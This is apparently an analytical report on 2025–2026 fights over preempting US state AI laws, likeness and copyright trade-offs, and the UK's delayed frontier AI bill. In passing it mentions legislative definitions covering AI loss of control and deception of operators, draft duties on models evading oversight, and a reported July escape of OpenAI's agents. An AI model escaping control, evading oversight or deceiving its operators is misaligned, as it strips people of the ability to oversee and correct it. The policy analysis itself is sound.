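Senator Lindsey Graham told reporters that Blackburn feared the text "may deny copyright protections", and that he was trying to get her and Cruz to agree. A ban on state laws would not have affected copyright, which is federal law, so she was presumably worried about likeness law. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported that Cruz insisted the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee".

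### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten, with new exemptions for laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and publicity rights. Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. Politico reported that she also hoped Cruz would now help her pass the Kids Online Safety Act.

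The amendment described the protected laws as "generally applicable" and listed examples, including laws on "rights of publicity, protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". But it protected them only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, and did so "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law. The full wording is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

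Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, were the first to explain the problem. In *The AI Moratorium*, posted that same night, they argued that the exemption probably failed to protect the ELVIS Act. They wrote that the Act almost exclusively targets AI systems, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which is close to the definition of a disproportionate burden. By the same logic, the more carefully a state had aimed a law at AI, the less the exemption would protect it.

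A defender could answer that the burden test applied only to the last item in the list, judge-made common law. Arnold and Bullock thought the punctuation suggested otherwise. They added that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular, so a test for common law alone would have had little purpose.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took the opposite view, that the compromise only named some laws the ban already exempted. A judge might well have agreed, at least in part, because it would be odd for Congress to name likeness laws and protect none of them. Arnold and Bullock also somewhat overstate how narrowly the ELVIS Act targets AI, since the Cash estate later used it against Coca-Cola over a human singer. The Act's basic protection for voices might therefore have survived, but its clause on AI tools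 was at serious risk of being blocked.

Even a good chance of winning in court would not have helped musicians much. Arnold and Bullock expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it, and a case about the meaning of "undue" could easily have lasted for much of the five years. The earlier text had no burden test, so the amendment may have weakened protection for some of the laws it was meant to save.

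### Monday, June 30

On Monday morning the ban seemed to have the votes. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes how two Trump allies worked to defeat it. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called the compromise "worse than the original" and persuaded Steve Bannon to give him an hour on Bannon's show, *War Room*. By Davis's count, 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Davis also lobbied Trump's staff to keep the president quiet, and Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she withdrew.

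Advocacy groups meanwhile sent the legal analysis to Senate leaders. More than 130 organisations, from Encode and the Future of Life Institute to the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, signed a letter against the compromise. The letter cited the ELVIS Act as a law that would probably fail the burden test. Songwriters of North America also rejected the deal. Its executive director, McAnally (2025), wrote that any moratorium would weaken "existing and future essential protections for creators".

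At about 8 p.m. Blackburn withdrew. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025), she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. An hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to strike the ban entirely.

Trump never publicly backed the compromise, although Cruz said the president had privately called it "terrific". Cruz withdrew it, telling the Senate that the deal had "protected the rights of creative artists" and would have passed easily, but that "outside interests" had opposed it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). After 4 a.m. on July 1, senators, including Cruz, voted 99–1 to strike the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

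### How much did the rights holders decide?

The 99–1 result makes the fight look more one-sided than it was. Opponents needed 51 votes, which meant all 47 Democrats and four Republicans. Paul and Hawley were already against the ban, and News From The States reported that Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson were expected to join Hawley. Those four could in theory have defeated it without Blackburn. But Republicans who disliked the ban could have used her deal as a reason to vote for it, until she abandoned the deal. Most of the other Republicans probably joined the opponents only when the outcome was clear.

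Musicians were part of the reason for Blackburn's original objection and the obvious reason the deal included a likeness exemption. They seem to have had less to do with the deal's collapse. The argument that the exemption was hollow came from lawyers who work on AI, and most of the pressure on Monday came from conservatives angry at technology companies. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) also treats the Republican split as the main cause, though Blackburn's office denies that Bannon changed her mind. But even Davis used the rights holders' cause, warning that "AI oligarchs" wanted to "steal every copyright in the world".

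The rights holders probably mattered most because others could cite their interests as a reason to oppose the ban. A senator from Tennessee could not easily defend a deal that endangered the ELVIS Act, and groups with different priorities understood that.

### If the exemption had worked

Blackburn would probably have kept the deal if Cruz's staff had left out the burden test and clearly protected laws on likeness and child safety, since she accepted it while she believed it protected those laws. Nothing in the deal protected frontier safety laws.

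Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits AI safety groups with helping to change Blackburn's mind, but argues that a ban on SB 1047-style laws alone would probably have passed. That is plausible, because musicians, parents and most attorneys general would have had little reason to oppose it. It is uncertain, though, because the governors' objection about states' powers would have applied to a narrower ban too, and Greene had complained that the original ban would help build "skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

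The performers' unions might not have been satisfied either. The exemption covered likeness but not copyright, so it did not protect California's law on training data disclosure, and it offered songwriters less than singers. SAG-AFTRA had opposed the whole ban from the start. But Blackburn, who had a vote, made the deal without waiting for the unions.

The ban might also have done less damage to the existing safety bills than it seems. California and New York could have refused about $10 million each and kept their laws. New York's share of the broadband programme equalled 0.3% of its state budget, compared with 22% in Montana, so the offer was most tempting to states that were less likely to regulate AI anyway. Cantwell warned that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could force states to accept the money by refusing to approve their broadband plans. That would have put SB 53 and the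 RAISE Act in serious trouble. Without that pressure, the ban would mainly have stopped poorer states from copying them.

### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering putting a ban in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Trump publicly supported the idea this time, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the effort was meant to head off rules in New York and California.

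The compromises under discussion would again have left AI safety laws at risk of being blocked. According to Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the compromises would have spared state laws on child safety and fraud, but Trump still opposed laws like the RAISE Act.

Much of the summer's coalition returned. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress, as did more than 290 state legislators. SAG-AFTRA and over 250 other organisations signed a letter organised by the advocacy group Demand Progress. Passing the ban through the defence bill was also harder, because the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Thune told Fox News that the ban was controversial.

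On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, but said leaders were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final text left the ban out, and Congress passed the bill that month. By then Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws.

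## The 2026 offer to trade state AI laws for likeness protection

Trump signed that order on December 11, 2025. It called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and told his administration to develop a national standard for Congress to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needed Congress, which had refused twice that year to override state AI laws.

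A ban with no concessions had failed, so the next attempts offered something in return. The order made a small concession by indicating that the administration's recommendation to Congress would spare state laws on children's online safety and "other topics as shall be determined", according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. The order did not name likeness laws among the exceptions.

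### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended barring states from regulating AI development or holding developers liable when someone else misuses their models, according to The National Law Review. The framework had broad exceptions, but it would almost certainly have preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they regulate developers directly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the framework, still thought it incomplete on company transparency, which is most of what those two laws require.

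The framework was more favorable to rights holders. It supported protecting people against digital replicas, and it advised Congress not to influence how courts decide whether training is fair use, because there were reasonable arguments on both sides. The Copyright Alliance (2026) welcomed this deference to judges, but in the same statement it "especially" applauded a Senate draft that would have taken the question away from them. The administration took a side in September, when the Justice Department urged Judge Stein to rule that training is fair use.

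### A ban on unlicensed training

The Senate draft was Marsha Blackburn's. She had published a summary in December, and her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named as endorsers Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, who had helped defeat her compromise with Ted Cruz six months earlier. She released the full text on March 18, two days before the White House framework. She had worked on her text with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). She told a hearing that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this".

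The draft bill from Blackburn's office is called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an abbreviation of its full title. It is nearly 300 pages long and combines bills by senators of both parties, few of which had reached a committee vote.

Under Title XV, copying copyrighted works without permission to train or create AI "shall not constitute fair use". The Common Pile researchers adopted this rule voluntarily. The title has no exemption for universities or small developers, and its definition of AI is broad enough to cover a diagnostic tool that a hospital trains on journal articles. It leaves open what happens to models trained before the law takes effect.

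Another clause covers distillation, the common practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The draft would presume that a distilled model contains copyrighted material unless its developer proved otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. That would largely rule out the method behind MixtureVitae, the dataset that relied on text from openly licensed models, since those models may have learned from unlicensed books.

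The draft would also make AI output infringing if it "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that this clause would make nearly every major model illegal, because everything a language model writes derives from its training data in some sense. That is probably too pessimistic, since copyright law already uses the term "derivative work" for something that takes protected expression, and judges could read the new clause the same way. But developers would have to operate for years without knowing how judges would read it.

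Title XIV, which is mostly about labelling AI-generated content, contains another training rule. It would let owners attach provenance information (a record of where a file came from) to their work. Nobody could knowingly use work carrying this information commercially to train AI without the owner's consent. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the owners could enforce this. A newspaper that did this for its archive could therefore refuse to let AI companies train on it even if negotiators dropped the fair use clause.

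For a frontier developer, these provisions would probably matter more than any of the draft's safety provisions. Licensing text on that scale would take years, and the Common Pile results suggest that models would perform worse without the missing text. But the delay wouldn't depend on how dangerous a model was, and a company might avoid some of it by training abroad, because US copyright law generally doesn't reach copying in other countries.

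### Subpoenas for training records

Title XIII contains the TRAIN Act, a bill by Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. It would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's training records without suing first. The owner would have to swear to believing in good faith that the developer had used their work, and a court clerk would have to issue the subpoena if the paperwork was in order. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had made the copies, according to congress.wiki's *TRAIN Act* (2025).

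These subpoenas are a federal answer to the problem that California's AB 412 was meant to solve. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that copyright owners would in effect certify their own eligibility. The existing copyright subpoena lets an owner who hasn't sued learn only who an anonymous infringer is, whereas these would reach a company's own data records. However, owners would have to keep the records confidential, and courts could punish a declaration made in bad faith. A larger problem is the number of possible subpoenas, since a frontier dataset contains the work of millions of people who could all honestly swear the declaration.

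The confidentiality rule also means that safety researchers would learn nothing from the subpoenas about dangerous material in a dataset.

### Duty of care and federal testing

The draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to their chatbots' users. Someone who died from a pathogen that a stranger had designed with a chatbot's help would not be a user. The duty seems aimed at cases like a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. It is narrower than the duty of care on "AI developers" that Blackburn's office describes.

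Title VII goes further and would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over death, illness, property damage or financial loss. It would also require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive court papers, which would have made it easier for Disney to serve its lawsuit on the Chinese company Minimax.

The main provisions on advanced AI are in Title VI. They come from the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The title covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, and would work as follows:

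- The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days, including classified tests and attempts by expert teams to break a model's safeguards.
- Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.
- Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, far more than under SB 53.
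- Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent federal oversight to Congress, and it would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.
- The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Title VI bars release only for developers that did not take part in the programme, so the government could not stop a participating company from releasing a dangerous model, even one that had failed every test. Title VI therefore gives the government much better information than SB 53 does, but hardly more power over release.

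The "incident data" in the draft would come from tests of how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary and deception of the model's operators. Companies would not have to report incidents that had already happened. The definitions are also very loose. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to a designer's or operator's instructions, so a chatbot that ignored a word limit would technically qualify.

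The Foundation for American Innovation's strongest objection is that the Energy Department could fail to protect model weights from theft. The weights fit on a thumb drive, foreign governments want them, and the department has a poor security record, with 159 successful intrusions into its networks between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against keeping copies of weights on government machines, but a weaker one against mandatory tests, which the department could run on the developer's own servers.

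The copyright and safety titles would also conflict. Title XV would turn a list of training data into evidence of infringement, while Title VI would require the developer to give that data to the government. Title VI has no clause protecting developers from copyright claims over the data they submit. Copyright suits have already made developers secretive about their data, and the two titles together would give them another reason to disclose as little as possible.

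### What the March draft did to state law

Accounts of the draft's effect on state safety laws conflict, mostly because they describe different versions. Blackburn's December summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes a section that would require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The section would also preempt state laws on catastrophic risk, as The National Law Review accurately reported in January.

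The March text omits both the federal reporting duties and the clause that displaced state reporting duties. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the replica title would displace state claims, with exceptions for older laws. Some other titles would override state rules that conflict with them, while the titles on children would let states set stricter rules. A final clause protects "generally applicable" laws.

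That last clause would not protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are not generally applicable, but nothing else in the March text seems to threaten them. A court could still find a conflict with federal law, though it is hard to see how publishing a safety plan in California would conflict with submitting a model to the Energy Department. Blackburn promoted the draft as "one federal rulebook", but it would probably have left the main state safety laws in force.

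### Fourteen supporters with two causes

On April 22 Blackburn's office published a list of supporters in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). It included four groups that work on AI safety and ten that represent copyright owners or creators, as well as parents' groups and conservative organisations.

| Supporter | What it praised |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Energy Department testing, data on loss of control, a permanent federal AI standards centre |
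| Alliance for Secure AI | Model evaluation, accountability and the provisions on jobs, as a starting point for negotiation |
| Encode AI | Blackburn's attention to national security |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Priority for families and workers, and rules that build public trust |
| Recording Industry Association of America | Protection from unlicensed training, deepfakes and voice clones |
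| Motion Picture Association | Blackburn's commitment to intellectual property and responsible innovation |
| National Music Publishers' Association | Protection from "fake fair use arguments" |
| Authors Guild | Clear, enforceable rules and legal certainty |
| News/Media Alliance | Respect for the rights of content creators |
| Copyright Alliance | The provisions on training |

No safety group mentioned copyright or likeness, and none of the ten rights holders' groups mentioned testing advanced systems. CreativeFuture, a film and television group, came closest by praising guardrails for the largest AI companies. SAG-AFTRA, the union that had supported both SB 1047 and the NO FAKES bill, was not on the list.

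The bill's supporters were a coalition of groups that each wanted a different part of it. This is a normal way to pass legislation and can work well as long as nobody removes one group's part, but it gives members little reason to defend each other's provisions. The film studios, for instance, praised Blackburn's "commitment" without endorsing any provision, and could easily have supported a later version with no safety testing.

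The safety groups were careful too. In its statement, Encode called the draft proof that Congress could "grapple with these questions" but did not ask senators to pass it.

### Three years of preemption for three bills

By June the White House was negotiating a smaller package with Blackburn and other senators. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in return, pass the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal requirement that online services verify users' ages, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*.

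The Kids Online Safety Act would require social media platforms to take reasonable care that their design features don't harm minors. It was probably the most valuable of the three to the negotiators, because the Senate had passed a version 91–3 in 2024 and few senators want to vote against it. NO FAKES added the support of record labels, studios and actors, and would place little burden on frontier developers.

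The package kept two provisions on frontier safety. One would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The other would require certain developers to address risks before releasing a model. The reported terms included neither the ban on unlicensed training nor mandatory testing by the Energy Department. Both omissions were unsurprising, because the White House had opposed the ban in its framework, and early that month Trump signed an order that set up only voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

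Blackburn's spokesperson denied that the package was "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" and described it as "subject-matter preemption", which displaces state law only in specific areas. If those areas included frontier model safety, as the December summary did, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would all have stopped applying. If they covered only the subjects of the three bills, the state laws would have survived, but then it is hard to see why the White House would have wanted the deal.

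A three-year freeze would also have covered several generations of frontier models.

### The House draft and its critics

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a competing draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

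Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but did not explain how that differs from preemption. The draft copies much of those laws' content. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework that covers the security of their model weights and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53.

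The draft is stricter than the state laws in some respects. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft provides for outside auditing, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte defines a category of "independent verification organization". State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

The safety groups still objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. His group had already launched advertisements in Trahan's state against a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

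On frontier safety alone, the draft arguably meets Steinhauser's test. A voter worried mainly about catastrophe would have reason to prefer it to SB 53, because one federal law with daily fines and auditors would cover every state. Carson worries about what would happen after it passed. States passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act within two years of each other, while Congress has passed no comparable law. A freeze would stop the states from acting and leave later changes to Congress, so if the federal rules proved too weak, nobody could strengthen them quickly.

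Rights holders would also lose a law that voice actors had asked Newsom to sign. The Trahan document said the draft would displace AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data.

### Why the package stalled

Blackburn's package never became law. By September 30 she was asking the Senate to pass NO FAKES alone, without preemption, which suggests she had given up on the trade for the time being.

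The package needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it had to win over some Democrats. Adding children's safety measures was a way to attract them, but it brought new opponents. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that the three online bills together would "fundamentally change the internet as we know it", and that age checks would effectively end anonymous use. The House also had its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which lacked the duty of care central to the Senate version.

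The negotiators were also divided. Raw Story describes a long and bitter disagreement between Cruz and Blackburn over how to regulate AI. Cruz cancelled a Commerce Committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By September he was working on a different AI bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about the bill from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text or settled who would run the safety tests, though Klobuchar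 insisted that government experts must take part.

On September 29, the day before he blocked NO FAKES, Cruz objected to a request to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent. He may have wanted to keep standalone safety bills from competing with his own talks. He stopped both halves of the April coalition's programme within two days, although neither half was an obstacle to the other.

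Any bill still pending will expire in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Cruz will then lose his chairmanship, most likely to Maria Cantwell, who led the Democratic opposition to the 2025 ban. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. He still wants state AI laws gone, so some version of the trade will probably return, but Democrats will be able to demand more in exchange.

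### Did the alliance help safety laws?

The case that it did starts with Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which on its own was one of many proposals waiting for a committee. Blackburn's draft combined it with provisions that record labels, film studios and newspapers badly wanted, and the resulting bill had the White House's attention. Four safety groups got their concerns into a major Republican bill that attacked "Big Tech" and carried Trump's name. Even the June package kept a requirement to deal with risks before release.

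The opposite argument is that likeness protection and the children's bills became concessions in exchange for removing state safety laws. The successive proposals support this argument more than the April list does.

| Proposal | Likeness | Training data | Frontier safety | State frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn summary, December 2025 | Federal replica right | Right to sue over use without consent | Safety protocols, reports to the government, mandatory testing | Displaced |
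| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | NO FAKES | Training not fair use, subpoenas | Mandatory testing | Apparently kept |
| Blackburn and White House package, June | NO FAKES | None reported | Federal standards centre, some duties before release | Probably displaced for three years |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | None reported | California's disclosure law displaced | Published safety plans, outside audits, daily fines | "Federalized" for three years |
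| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | None reported | None reported | Duty to prevent catastrophe, power to block releases | Displaced |

Every version that Blackburn negotiated included likeness protection. The copyright provisions disappeared once the White House was bargaining over the terms, and a vaguer provision replaced mandatory testing. One would expect this if developers and their allies in the administration were choosing which demands to accept, since NO FAKES would burden them least. A company facing new state laws every year would gladly accept a right against voice clones in exchange for three years without such laws.

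The safety groups endorsed a draft that seems to have left SB 53 alone, and two of them publicly criticised the House draft as soon as it appeared, so it would be wrong to accuse them of abandoning state law. They did risk Blackburn using their endorsements to show that her effort was serious about safety, then changing the terms.

The September talks fit neither account well. They produced the strongest frontier safety provision of the five, a federal power to block a release, with no reported role for rights holders. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July may have contributed more to that provision than any alliance did. The provision still came with preemption, so state safety laws were at risk whether or not anyone offered artists something in return.

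If the trade comes back in 2027, the important question will be whether rights holders would refuse NO FAKES if it came with a ban on state safety laws. In 2025 the performers' unions and songwriters did something similar when they asked senators to drop the whole ban rather than seeking an exemption for artists. The major labels' trade group did not join them.

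## The United Kingdom: a copyright dispute and a delayed AI bill

California and New York passed their replica laws and safety laws as separate bills, and neither kind delayed the other. British ministers, by contrast, were planning in June 2025 to cover copyright and AI safety in a single bill, which postponed the safety rules by at least a year. By early December 2026 they had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

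### Two separate plans

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers planned a short bill on large language models within months of taking office. It would have required companies to hand over their models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025). Some developers already did this voluntarily.

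Copyright was a different project. UK law lets people copy works for automated analysis if their research is non-commercial, but a company training a commercial product in Britain generally needs permission. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options:

- leave the law alone
- require a licence in every case
- create a broad text and data mining exception
- create the same exception, but let rights holders opt out

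Ministers preferred the exception with an opt-out, which resembles the European Union's rule. Rights holders objected that an opt-out makes them responsible for protecting their work. A songwriter would have to mark every copy of a song, including copies on websites she doesn't control, and would struggle to catch a developer that ignored the mark.

The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The government later reported that about 88% of those who answered through its online survey wanted licences in every case, and 3% chose the option ministers preferred. People with a stake in the answer chose to respond, so these figures are weak evidence of what the general public thought, but they did show ministers how much organised opposition they would face. On the closing day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush,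 released an album of recordings of empty studios.

### Peers against ministers

No bill contained the opt-out, so its opponents proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered matters such as digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed making AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they trained on, so that existing copyright law could be enforced.

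Peers first added a version of Kidron's amendment in January 2025, and the elected House of Commons removed it. The Lords voted for disclosure four more times in May and early June, each time by a majority of more than 100, and the Commons kept rejecting it. MPs rejected one version on the ground that it would require public spending, which the Commons controls. Kidron said ministers "have shafted the creative industries", and Elton John and Paul McCartney backed the campaign against the government's copyright plans.

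The Lords can delay a government bill but usually give way in the end. They did so in June, in return for a government promise to publish, by 18 March 2026, an economic assessment of the four options and a report on AI's use of copyright works (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, 2026). The final act contained no disclosure duty. *AI and copyright*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described the act as providing stepping stones towards reform.

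Throughout the dispute, ministers said the data bill was the wrong place to address copyright. In May the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Commons that a separate "comprehensive" bill should deal with it. But the only AI bill the government had planned was the short one on testing models.

### Why ministers postponed the safety bill

The safety bill was already late by then. The government had meant to publish it before Christmas 2024, but three Labour sources said it would now wait until at least the summer of 2025, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (24 February 2025) attributed the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration. A Labour source said the government was reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

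Vice-President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris that month, and Britain had declined to sign the summit's declaration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the bill had been delayed in response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. A commentary from Queen Mary University of London, *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, noted another explanation in the press, that ministers hoped to avoid US tariffs. None of these accounts gave copyright as a reason, and the consultation was still open on the day The Guardian reported the delay.

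The second postponement involved copyright. On 7 June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle would replace the short bill with the comprehensive one, covering both safety and copyright. The new bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislation for the coming session and which several sources expected in May 2026. A government source told the paper that ministers hoped to resolve the copyright dispute through the new bill and would start serious work on it after the data bill had passed. Hockley (2025) noted in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* that the Lords were about to vote again on disclosure.

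The delay reportedly grew longer partly because copyright was folded into a wider bill, but nobody seems to have said publicly that copyright held up the testing rules. Kyle presented the wider bill as a way to settle copyright, and its effect on the testing rules got much less attention.

The effect could still have been large. The short bill placed one duty on a few companies, and the public would probably have supported it. In a survey published that March by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, nearly nine in ten people wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. After June, the bill had to wait for a settlement between the music industry and AI developers, who were far from agreeing.

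### After the opt-out

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the day it was due, dropped the opt-out as the preferred option. According to Birketts' *Copyright and artificial intelligence UK government report March 2026* (2026), the government would not proceed with any of the four options for now. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the outcome "a pause and reset".

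That decision gives a rough test of whether the copyright dispute crowded out the safety bill. If the need to solve copyright had been the main obstacle, ministers could have returned to the short version of the bill once they had paused copyright reform. A new session of Parliament began in 2026, but the government introduced neither the short bill nor the comprehensive one. The test is imperfect because Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and brought his own priorities.

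Rights holders did not get a law of their own either. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose training data, passed 10,000 signatures. The government answered in August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, sent the minister for creative industries a letter titled *AI and copyright* (2026). She asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and when the government would launch a consultation on digital replicas it had scheduled for the summer.

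### "Currently illegal"

At the Labour conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law stood in the way. He said it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, asked lawyers about the claim.

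John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the copyright owners have to sue. A developer could also train lawfully on material it owned or licensed. If Narayan were right, the copyright exception his government preferred until March 2026 would have lifted Britain's only ban on frontier training.

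British copyright law also does very little about models trained elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies, because the model did not store the works. Most of the advanced models that worry MPs come from the United States and China. Copyright did not prevent their training abroad, and after the Getty ruling it would not easily keep them out of Britain.

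Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the court decides that a model's weights can be an infringing copy, companies that bring foreign models into Britain could face claims. Copyright would then restrain AI companies much more, but it would be a poor replacement for a safety law because liability would depend on whether a model had memorised photographs rather than on how dangerous it was.

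### Where a frontier AI bill stands

On 8 September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposes the bill, and bills like it rarely become law without government help.

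The closest thing to government legislation on AI is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as health, energy and water. In October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to use the bill against the risk of losing control of AI, for instance by having near misses identified and reported (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In a speech the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

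Ministers then proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would restore much of the 2024 plan. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, described the cyber bill without mentioning such a power. Burnham announced no frontier AI bill that day. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the group in 2027, and the government intends to seek that agreement before any dedicated domestic law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

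Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

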